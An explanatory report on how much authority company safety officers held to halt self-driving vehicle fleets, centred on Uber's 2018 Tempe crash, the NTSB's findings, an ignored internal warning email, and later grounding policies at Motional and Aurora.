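# What authority company safety officers held in self-driving vehicle failures

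## What a safety officer can do, and who regulates self-driving vehicles

Companies have tested self-driving vehicles on American public roads for more than a decade, and some now sell driverless rides. A few of these programmes have had serious failures. In March 2018 a test vehicle from the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In 2025 and 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had problems involving school buses and freeways.

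Such failures have technical causes, but they also raise the question of whether anyone responsible for safety inside the company had the power to stop the vehicles. A safety officer is any employee whose main job is to judge and reduce the risk of the company's product, whatever the job title. A safety officer's authority may range from halting a whole fleet with a phone call to only writing a memo about it. The same question of authority now applies to the companies that train the most capable AI models, which also employ safety officers.

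### Safety drivers and remote assistants

A self-driving vehicle under test usually has a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat and must take over when the automation fails. Uber called its safety drivers vehicle operators. They had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

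A driverless robotaxi has no such backup on board. Instead, remote assistants in an office help when the vehicle meets something it cannot handle. If a fallen tree blocks a street, for example, the car stops and sends camera pictures to a remote assistant, who tells it to go round the block. The software then does the driving. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, also separates advising a vehicle from driving it. A remote assistant may give the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or alert it that it needs to come to a safe stop. Anyone who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver. Remote drivers need a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's licence, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a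 summary by the law firm Sidley.

A safety driver can stop the car they are sitting in, and a remote assistant can stop a car remotely. Neither job normally includes grounding, which means taking all or part of a fleet out of service. A software fault is present in every car running that version, so stopping one car leaves the others on the road with the same fault.

California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can offer commercial service. A company must complete 50,000 miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Someone inside the company has to decide that the vehicles are ready at each step, and again for each new software version.

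### Four degrees of power

At a hypothetical robotaxi company, the safety officer learns that the newest software brakes late for cyclists after dark. Her options depend on which of four powers she holds.

- She can advise. She writes to the head of engineering and recommends a delay. He reads the note, disagrees, and puts the software on the cars that evening.
- She can escalate, which means passing the concern up to people with more power to act on it. She takes it past the head of engineering to the chief executive, who has to hear her out and then decides to go ahead anyway.
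- She can withhold release approval, a required sign-off before a vehicle or software version goes into use. She refuses to sign, and the software stays off the cars until engineers fix the braking.
- She can stop operations. The software is already on the road when the fault comes to light, and she orders every car back to the depot that night without asking for anyone's consent. This is stop authority.

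Release approval is weaker than it looks because it covers only what has not yet gone into use. An officer who can block next month's software may have no authority over the cars already on the street, even though some faults appear only once cars are in use.

Real arrangements often don't fit neatly into one of these four categories. According to the NTSB, Uber introduced what it called concern reporting after the Tempe crash, which let any employee report a problem and request a suspension of testing. This gave employees a right to escalate, but someone else still decided whether to suspend testing. A company might also let its safety officer stop the cars but let the chief executive restart them an hour later. Such a stop is weaker than one that holds until the safety officer lifts it, but it still has some value because a particular person must take responsibility for restarting.

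A job title shows almost nothing about which of the four powers a person holds. A "chief safety officer" could hold any of them, and so could a mid-level manager whose title does not mention safety. The NTSB lists the typical duties of a safety manager as holding safety briefings, assessing operational risks and loss prevention, and maintaining the safety culture. A person could do all of this without the authority to halt a vehicle. Better evidence includes written procedures, the list of people who must sign a release, and what happened the last time somebody tried to use the power. Airlines must provide some of this evidence in writing. Under the aviation rules in the eCFR, the US government's online code of federal regulations, an airline's manual must state the duties, responsibilities and authority of its required managers.

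A safety officer's reporting line, meaning the person or body she answers to, can affect whether senior leaders hear her concerns. If the officer in the invented company answers to the head of operations, whose targets are miles driven and cities launched, then the person she most needs to contradict sets her pay and can stop her concerns from going further. An officer who answers to the chief executive or the board can take a concern past the head of operations. Uber had no dedicated safety manager in 2018, and its head of operations carried out the duties of one. The company later moved its operational safety and training teams into a separate safety department, independent of development and testing. A drawback of independence is that people outside operations may hear about a problem later than those who run the cars every day.

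### Safety management systems

A safety management system (SMS) is a company-wide set of policies, risk reviews, checks and training for controlling safety risk. Aviation developed the idea and other transport industries took it up. The NTSB lists four parts:

- safety policy, which defines methods, processes and organisational structure
- safety risk management, which determines whether the company needs new controls on risk or changes to existing ones
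- safety assurance, which continually examines whether the controls work and looks for new sources of risk
- safety promotion, which covers training and communication.

For the late-braking software, policy would specify who reviews a new version before release. Risk management would identify the braking fault and add a control, perhaps keeping the cars off busy cycling streets at night. Assurance would then monitor the cars in service to check whether the control worked. Promotion would include making sure that remote assistants on the night shift knew how to report a near miss and expected someone to read the report.

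A company can have all four parts and still give its safety officer only the power to advise. Aviation addresses this in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), which requires an airline to identify an "accountable executive" who has final authority over operations, controls the money and staff they require, and keeps ultimate responsibility for safety performance. Other managers advise this executive on how well the SMS is working. The airline must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. These requirements first applied to large airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration's final rule, *Safety Management Systems*, later extended them to commuter and on-demand operators and commercial air tours.

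The accountable executive is whoever already runs the operation, not a safety officer, so the aviation model gives the safety staff no veto. But the model establishes in writing, before any accident, who can stop the flights, and makes it hard for a company to claim afterwards that nobody in particular had decided to continue.

California's 2026 rules use the same four parts but leave out the accountable executive. A company applying for a permit must submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The safety case must describe the company's SMS under the four headings, give examples of safety incidents and how the company dealt with them, and explain how the company applies lessons to its work. The California DMV's list of what the SMS description must contain does not include the name or rank of the person who may halt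 the fleet.

### What each regulator can do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, sets and enforces safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how vehicles operate on public roads. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, and the agency can investigate suspected defects. The usual remedy is a recall, a formal correction that the company files with the agency. For a self-driving car, that often means a software update. NHTSA does not approve a company's safety arrangements in advance. For nearly a decade it has encouraged companies to publish safety self-assessments, but it neither approves nor comments on them, according to another law firm's summary, Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

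The NTSB is an independent federal agency that Congress has charged with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and issues recommendations, but it cannot enforce them. After Tempe, the NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA, the governor of Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber's self-driving division. In each letter, it said it "would appreciate a response within 90 days". In one recommendation, it asked NHTSA to make self-assessments compulsory for companies testing on public roads, but in May 2026 Covington still described the assessments as voluntary.

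California's DMV has more direct control over the cars, because nobody may run a self-driving vehicle on the state's public roads without its permit. Under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2026 rules for commercial service, the department can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit. It can also impose milder restrictions by limiting the fleet's size, area or hours, or by requiring a test driver back in the car. The department must normally give 30 days' written notice before a suspension. However, it can act at once if a company has misrepresented safety information, if its driving system is under an open federal recall, or if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", which broadly means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone could finish investigating. The earlier rules, in force in 2023, let the department suspend a permit immediately if it found the vehicles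 "not safe for the public's operation". After a suspension, the company must keep the affected cars out of service until it satisfies the department that it has dealt with the problem.

Since July 2026, that year's rules have also let police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers send a robotaxi company a message marking out an emergency area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

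The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates robotaxi passenger service. A robotaxi company needs the commission's permit to carry passengers and the DMV's permit for the vehicles. The DMV's new rules did not change the commission's requirements. The two agencies can reach different decisions about the same fleet.

### Questions for each case, and the evidence

When a regulator suspends a permit, it takes cars off the road that someone inside the company might have stopped earlier. Four questions help establish whether anyone could have done so.

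1. Could a safety officer stop operations alone? A written rule or a recorded use of the power is good evidence. An executive's assurance after the event that anyone could have spoken up is poor evidence.
2. Who could overrule that person? This includes anyone who could restart the vehicles, or release software over the officer's objection.
3. What did people escalate, and with what result? A warning that reached the chief executive and changed nothing points to a different failure from a warning that never left the team.
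4. How did regulators treat the role? They might require a company to name a responsible person, or settle for a document about safety, or penalise the company and leave its internal arrangements alone.

NTSB reports are useful for learning who held which duties, because investigators interview staff and collect company records. But the NTSB does not "assign fault or blame", so a finding of probable cause does not establish that anyone broke the law. Federal law also keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

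When a company commissions a report on itself, as Cruise did from a law firm after the 2023 crash, the investigators may see internal messages that no outsider would get. But the company also chooses the scope, and the investigators may not ask about anything outside it. Safety reports that companies write for the public are less informative. Covington describes the voluntary self-assessments as mostly high-level narrative, and a general account of a company's safety philosophy is unlikely to show who could ground the fleet on a particular night.

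Lawsuits can reveal emails and names that appear nowhere else. But a complaint contains only one side's allegations, and if the parties settle, no court rules on whether they were true.

If no document shows a safety officer ordering a stop, it may be that nobody had the power to order one, or that somebody had it but saw no reason to use it or was afraid to.

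## Uber's Tempe crash and how the company was judged

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, some way from the nearest crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, and Uber's software had been driving it for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

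By the day after the crash, Uber had stopped testing on public roads in every city, so the company could evidently halt its fleet at short notice. Whether anyone in a safety job could have ordered that halt a week earlier depends on how the division had assigned responsibility.

### Who looked after safety

Uber set up its self-driving division in 2015 with 40 employees, and by the time of the crash it had more than 1,000. In Tempe, a site manager and 16 supervisors oversaw 254 safety drivers and 40 test cars. According to the NTSB, the division had no safety department, and its head of operations, who was also its safety manager, had no experience in safety management. It also had no formal safety plan and no document setting out which people and departments had to assess risk, so an employee with a serious concern had no written guide to who could act on it.

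The division did have a list of Uber's corporate values. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*, a background document from the investigation, reproduces the list, which includes "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets." An employee could have used these values to argue either for or against a risky test.

The same document mentions a "technical System Safety team" and distinguishes it from the standalone operational safety division that Uber lacked, but does not describe the team's duties. In engineering, system safety usually means looking for hazards in the design of hardware and software, rather than checking how safety drivers behave or deciding how many people should sit in each car. If Uber used the term in the usual way, its safety specialists were studying the technology, while the operations department, which had to keep the test cars running,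 was also responsible for the safety of its own work. The NTSB's reports do not record that the system safety team had release approval or stop authority.

It is also unclear who led the team in March 2018. The operations report lists Noah Zych, who represented Uber in the investigation, as head of system safety, but NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists him as chief of staff.

Uber later commissioned an outside review of its safety culture, led by the law firm LeClairRyan and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018). The reviewers recommended appointing a senior manager for operational safety. They also wanted managers to verify that every position in the division had a complete, up-to-date job description, which suggests that some did not.

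### Three decisions a safety officer might have contested

Three earlier choices left Vasquez as the last protection for anyone in front of the car. The NTSB attributes all three to the division and names no individual who made them.

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The other, the co-pilot, kept notes on a laptop about the software's behaviour, called out road signs and reported anything abnormal in the driving. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, after fitting a tablet that cut most note-taking to one or two touches of the screen. Uber told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including Cruise, used two people. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified note-taking, but a lone safety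 driver now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody else was watching for hazards.

A safety officer could have objected to the decision by pointing to what other companies did. Uber's head of operations was responsible for judging the risk but was badly placed to object, because Uber's description suggests that the decision came from operations.

Uber also restricted its software's emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, or a very abrupt application of the brakes. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. No alarm sounded when the second began. If the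 car could still avoid the collision when the second ended, it braked as hard as its limits allowed; otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Uber included the pause because of false alarms, since a test car that brakes violently for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB does not record how many of those followed sudden braking. The NTSB thought a momentary pause might be reasonable in a system still under development, but much harder to defend when the car would not brake hard afterwards to soften an impact.

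The XC90 also came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. These systems switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber both told the NTSB that the two sets of equipment were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo had enabled Uber to build the cars this way.

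Uber's and Volvo's systems were incompatible, but engineers could fix this. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had changed the frequency of its radars and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority. Volvo's systems then stayed on during testing. A safety officer with authority to approve releases could have asked for that work before the cars went on the road.

Uber had switched off one automatic safeguard and limited another, assuming that a person would step in, and it had also halved the number of people in the car. The NTSB objected to the combination of these choices, though each had a defensible reason on its own.

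### The last 5.6 seconds

The timings below come from the NTSB's reconstruction. Those for Volvo's disabled system come from a simulation that Volvo ran for the investigation.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez and the disabled Volvo system |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg about 350 feet away and classes her as a vehicle | |
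| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or travel along the next lane | At 3.9 seconds the car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | At 2.5 seconds Volvo's warning would have sounded |
| 1.5 | Classes her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | At 1.4 seconds Volvo's system would have started to brake |
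| 1.2 | Classes her as a bicycle directly ahead; the one-second pause begins | At about 1 second Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Whenever the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. It never classed her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even when it did recognise them as pedestrians. Yet Uber's training course taught safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, and Vasquez and others told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Anyone comparing the training course with the software's design could have noticed the mismatch before the crash.

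The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. Full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car before it reached her. A co-pilot might have shouted a warning in that time, or might have been looking at the laptop. A co-pilot could have made more difference earlier in the evening. Vasquez's account streamed the show from 9:16 p.m. until 9:59, covering the entire trip, and she would have found that hard to do beside a colleague. The NTSB likewise described the second person as both another observer and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities.

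The one-second pause probably made less difference. When it began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, roughly 73 feet from the point of impact. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, braking at Uber's permitted maximum from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Removing the pause alone would have changed little because the software had recognised the danger so late. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast.

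The evidence on Volvo's system is stronger. Volvo simulated 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to get clear, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system's pedestrian detection also worked only up to 43 mph, about the speed of Uber's car. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results when it tested the same model at the same speed on a closed course. The car either avoided a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

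### Phones, cameras and spot checks

Uber had a rule against phone use and a way to enforce it. There were posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe with a reminder that phones were not allowed in the left seat, and a camera in each car faced the driver. On the night of the crash, that camera recorded Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break along the same stretch of Mill Avenue.

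Under Uber's disciplinary policy, using a phone while operating a test car was a critical infraction punishable by dismissal. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used camera footage to identify 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, who should also have been dismissed under the policy.

The true number of violations was probably higher. Managers told the NTSB that they checked footage infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible infraction, and Uber could not document how often. The company encouraged drivers to report one another, but after it removed the co-pilots, a driver normally had no colleague in the car to see violations. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times, had no disciplinary record, and had received an award for her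 performance in the last quarter of 2017.

A safety officer could have read the 18 cases as a warning about relying on drivers to monitor the automation, a problem that dismissing individual drivers would not have solved. People monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails, which psychologists call automation complacency. The NTSB cited decades of research on it, in fields from air traffic control to shipping, and concluded that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring.

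### Robbie Miller's email

At least one manager did see a pattern. On March 13, 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller sent an 890-word email to division head Eric Meyhofer, software vice president Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information published the email in December 2018. Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* that Miller was an operations manager in the testing-operations group, although MyJoyOnline gives his job as operations manager for Uber's self-driving trucks. Neither post would have made him a safety officer.

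Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He said that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and that the fleet was hitting something every 15,000 miles. Safety drivers had to take over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. Miller also wrote that several drivers did not appear to have been properly vetted or trained, and that repeated infractions for poor driving rarely led to dismissal.

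In one of the three incidents he described, a car drove along a pavement for several metres, and managers "essentially ignored" it until he spoke up. In another, a driver in the next lane avoided a collision only by swerving. He also complained that senior managers left the records of such events unread for days or weeks.

Uber's own figure of 37 crashes and incidents in about a year and a half works out to roughly two a month, far fewer than Miller's one every other day. But the 37 cover only cars in autonomous mode. Miller blamed the human drivers as well as the technology, so he was probably also counting damage that happened while people were driving. According to Gizmodo, fifteen former and five current employees corroborated the email's assertions to The Information.

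Miller proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85%, halting tests after every accident and immediately reviewing all incidents, even minor ones. He wanted more staff to have access to the incident database. Packt Hub reported that he also proposed giving everyone on the project, from developers to safety drivers, authority to ground the fleet if they saw a safety problem. His request suggests that employees probably did not already have this authority. Miller had previously worked at Waymo, and wrote that he would not have been surprised to see its entire fleet grounded for weeks after an incident like the one on the pavement. He was relying on his recollection of Waymo's practices and gave no documented example of such a grounding.

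The executives reportedly did not reply, but Miller's superior told him that the team would look into the matter. Miller left Uber the same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), and later joined a self-driving truck company run by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired. Miller wrote his complaint before the crash, so this history may give less reason to doubt it than if he had written it afterward. When The Information asked for comment, Uber said its team was focused on returning to the road safely, but it did not address his specific claims.

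No published account describes any change to testing in the five days after the email. The NTSB's records for the car that killed Herzberg show only routine maintenance in that period: a scheduled sensor recalibration on March 13 and four new tyres on March 15. One source told The Information that the company's review after the crash covered the problems Miller had raised. The NTSB's final report does not discuss the email, so it does not establish which of the seven recipients had read it by March 18 or whether any of them considered pausing testing.

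Miller's proposal went further than the concern reporting that Uber introduced after the crash, which let employees request a suspension but not order one.

### What the NTSB concluded

In November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of safety drivers, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine and that Arizona's transportation department had not overseen testing sufficiently.

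Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB correctly focused on the loss of vigilance that follows dozens of uneventful trips, but then inexplicably named the driver who had lost it as the cause and treated Uber as a mere contributor. His objection has force, because a company that designs a safety system around a task people reliably fail at bears much of the responsibility when one of them fails. But Vasquez also chose to stream a show for the whole trip, against a rule she had learned in training, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In a concurring statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that Uber's managers had also shown automation complacency when they decided they no longer needed a second person in the car.

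The NTSB made six recommendations. Two asked NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. Two asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review it. One asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Only one asked Uber to act, by finishing its safety management system, which the company expected to take until about 2024.

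None of the NTSB's six recommendations called for a safety officer with the authority to stop testing, or for companies to name the person who could halt it. The NTSB addressed its recommendation for Uber to Eric Meyhofer, the chief executive of Uber's self-driving division, who had also been the first named recipient of Miller's email.

In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB (2019) acknowledged improvements at Uber's self-driving division and said it remained concerned about safety culture at other developers.

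### Arizona and the prosecutors

Arizona had no permit to revoke. Under an executive order the governor signed on March 1, 2018, companies testing with a person in the car had to follow ordinary traffic law and little else. They did not have to file an application or a safety statement, and Uber had filed neither. On March 26, eight days after the crash, the governor told the state's transportation department to suspend Uber's testing. Uber had already stopped a week earlier, so the order only kept it from restarting. The company closed its Tempe operation in May.

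Arizona did not change its rules for other developers, and in November 2019 the NTSB pointed out that they could still test there exactly as Uber had.

Prosecutors considered whether Uber was criminally liable before they charged the driver. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for the death. She did not explain her reasoning in her short letter, so it is unclear from the letter whether she thought the law did not cover a company's decisions about staffing and braking, or thought the evidence was too weak. The case then went back to Maricopa County.

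A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors charged no executive or manager. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, there was no trial at which lawyers might have questioned Uber's managers in public about the removal of the co-pilots.

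The only person who received a criminal sentence could stop just one car, while the people who could have stopped Uber's fleet answered to investigators whose recommendations were not binding.

### Would stop authority have saved Herzberg?

If Uber had employed a safety officer with the authority to stop testing in March 2018, and that officer had received Miller's email and halted testing while someone checked his claims, the car would not have been on Mill Avenue on March 18. Accidents, a car on the pavement and unread incident records would have justified a week's pause, even if the officer did not know about the streaming or understand the software flaw.

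An officer could also have acted months earlier, in autumn 2017, when Uber chose to remove the co-pilots from its test cars while other companies still used two people. An officer with release approval over that change could have insisted on keeping the co-pilots until Volvo's braking worked alongside Uber's software, or until supervisors regularly checked the driver-facing cameras. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had two people in each car, Volvo's systems switched on and a camera that alerted drivers and their supervisors to inattention. It kept the cars to a one-mile loop and a maximum of 25 mph. Uber could have imposed the speed limit and brought back the second person at any time, without new technology.

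There are good reasons to doubt that an officer would have done any of this. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. In most of the recorded incidents another driver had hit the test car, so an officer might have seen a programme with many minor collisions and no sign that a death was likely. The published accounts of Miller's email do not mention the braking restrictions or Volvo's disabled system, and an officer who accepted his milder remedies might have left that fatal combination in place. Even an 85% cut, if Uber had spread it evenly, would have left six cars running in Tempe, any of which could have met a pedestrian at night.

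A more basic objection is that Meyhofer, who ran the division, almost certainly had the power to halt its tests already. He was also one of the people Miller emailed. If he read the email and kept the cars running, giving someone else the same power would have helped only if that person was more willing to use it.

A safety officer might have been more willing than an Uber executive to pause the tests. Uber planned to launch a robotaxi service in Arizona, so an executive who paused the tests would have delayed a product he was responsible for. An officer whose main job was to reduce risk would have had less to lose by stopping them, provided the officer did not report to the head of operations. The officer would also have needed to see the incident records and camera footage, which Uber's managers often did not examine.

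An officer with that access and independence would probably have prevented the death. The best chance was in autumn 2017, when the officer could have refused to let the cars go out with only one person in each. The authority to stop testing probably would not have been enough alone if the officer had seen only what Uber's managers were looking at in March 2018.

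## Safety departments and internal warnings, 2018 to September 2023

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after its car killed Elaine Herzberg, its self-driving division had a safety department for the first time. A new hire with long experience in safety management headed it. Uber also hired an aviation safety specialist to run the operational safety team, which it had moved out of the operations department.

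Under the new arrangement, according to the NTSB, the head of operational safety reported to the head of safety, so the operations department no longer judged the risk of its own work. The NTSB does not say who the head of safety reported to. If it was Eric Meyhofer, who ran the division, he could still overrule the safety department.

After the crash, an internal audit at Uber proposed that software pass tests offline and on a closed track before the company tried it on public streets. Any change to the tablet that safety drivers used would also need approval and testing before it went to the whole fleet. If this rule had existed in 2017, someone would have had to approve the tablet that helped Uber stop using co-pilots. The NTSB's summary of the audit does not specify who would approve such changes.

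The safety management system took longer, and was still at an early stage when NTSB investigators visited in May 2019. The head of operational safety thought the full version could take four or five years. Explaining the system's purpose at a 2020 symposium, Christopher SanGiovanni, the division's director of organisational safety, said the company now looked "at the risk of the entire enterprise we are putting on the road", including how well the people in the cars did their jobs (FreightWaves, *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*). A review that broad would have covered the removal of the co-pilots.

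The NTSB thought these organisational changes might do more good in the long run than the technical ones. In its formal conclusion, it said more cautiously that Uber's plans had begun to address the failings that contributed to the crash.

By August 2019 the head of safety was Nat Beuse, who had previously directed vehicle safety research at NHTSA. His office developed safety standards for the self-driving technology and oversaw operational and engineering safety, according to the Center for Automotive Research's short biography *Nat Beuse*.

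Beuse also defended Uber publicly at an industry conference that month. He objected to the perception that the company had been "doing something way crazy" before the crash and said its internal review showed otherwise (Finlay, 2019, *Uber Improves 'Safety Culture' in Aftermath of Fatal AV Accident*). Three months later, the NTSB found that the division's safety culture had been inadequate. An officer who defends an employer in public may still oppose it internally, so the remark is little evidence of what Beuse had the power to stop.

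### Asking for a halt and ordering one

Uber's "concern reporting" gave employees the right to request a suspension of testing. It was a more formal channel than the email Robbie Miller had sent in March 2018, but the cars could keep running until somebody approved the request. The NTSB's description does not specify who granted or refused requests, how quickly they had to answer, or whether an employee could appeal.

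Motional, a joint venture between Hyundai and the parts supplier Aptiv, published a fuller account of a similar scheme, which it called the Red Button (Motional, 2021). The name referred to both a physical emergency shut-off switch in each driverless vehicle and an electronic ticket that any employee could file about any hazard, from unwanted driving behaviour to the careless use of power tools.

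A ticket filed at Motional alerted a local triage team, which analysed the problem and recommended a response to the executive in charge of the region, who decided what to do. Filing a ticket did not automatically halt operations. Afterwards staff looked for the root cause, chose a fix and tracked it until they could close the ticket. The company promised confidentiality and no punishment for people who filed tickets.

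At Motional, the regional executive decided whether to ground the cars, and neither the employee who filed the ticket nor the triage team could do so. Sorting the tickets first made sense, because a badly guarded saw is no reason to recall a fleet. But Motional could have halted the cars automatically when a ticket concerned their driving and left the other tickets to triage.

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, has described its policy in three different ways. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, wrote in *Putting Safety into Practice* (2019) that all employees "are empowered to ground the fleet" if they identify a safety risk. Aurora's *Safety at Scale* (2022) said any employee could "request we halt operations". Beuse, who by then worked for Aurora, told Tech Brew in February 2024 that any employee could ground a fleet with no questions asked, and that the company had a process for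 adjudicating the matter.

The three accounts are compatible if the fleet stops as soon as an employee asks and someone decides afterwards whether to restart it. Employees would then have real, though temporary, authority to stop the fleet. But if the trucks keep driving until the request is adjudicated, Aurora's employees can only request a stop, and the word "ground" overstates their authority. Beuse did not name the people who adjudicate.

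What the vehicles do while a decision is pending matters most in practice. Suppose an engineer notices at six in the evening that the cars are braking late for cyclists, and the person who must decide cannot study the evidence until nine the next morning. If the engineer can only request a stop, the cars may spend the night on the road unless the engineer persuades a manager to bring them in. If the engineer can order the stop, the cars spend the night in the depot, and a manager has to justify sending them out again. There is a good argument for stopping first, at least for faults in how the vehicles drive, because a mistaken refusal could kill someone, while a mistaken stop loses the company a night's testing or fares.

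Companies understandably worry that if everyone has this power, one nervous or resentful employee could disrupt the whole operation and affect customers of a commercial service. Aurora addressed this by teaching new employees on their first day what might justify a grounding and advising them to err on the side of caution. Urmson wrote that employees felt comfortable using the policy, but he didn't say how many groundings there had been or describe any. A few dated examples, including one in which the employee turned out to be wrong and suffered no consequences, would have been much better evidence.

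Aurora's process for ordinary safety concerns was easier for employees to check. Beuse told Tech Brew that any employee could use an internal website to look up every concern his team had reviewed in the previous two years. An engineer could therefore see whether the team had suppressed a warning. While at Uber, Miller had similarly asked for wider access to the incident database.

### Outside advice and the sale of Uber's division

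Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed the safety material that Uber published in November 2018. In *Uber ATG Safety Report* (Koopman, 2018), he described it as perhaps the most thorough set of such reports so far, but he thought that most of its section on system safety consisted of plans. The software development process shown in Uber's diagram relied on fixing bugs found in testing and included no function for monitoring the quality of the process itself.

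Koopman suggested an independent monitor inside Uber to make sure staff followed the safety procedures. He also wanted the company to publish regular report cards on its progress and data on how often its safety drivers became distracted. An internal monitor would have had reason to check in-car camera footage even when nobody had complained.

In October 2019 Uber set up a board of six outside advisers, as LeClairRyan's review had recommended. According to VentureBeat's *Uber announces independent self-driving safety and responsibility board* (2019), the board was to review the division's policies and suggest changes. The chairman ran an aviation safety consultancy, and the other members included a former Boeing test pilot and a former president of an insurance industry body for highway safety. Koopman had wanted to see whether the board would have technical expertise in autonomy and software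 safety. One member was a robotics academic, but most came from other fields.

The board met quarterly. Miller sent his email five days before Herzberg's death, so a board on that schedule would probably not have discussed it until long afterwards. Outside advisers, whose careers do not depend on the company, can notice it taking on more risk over a year or two, but they are badly placed to respond to a warning that needs action within days.

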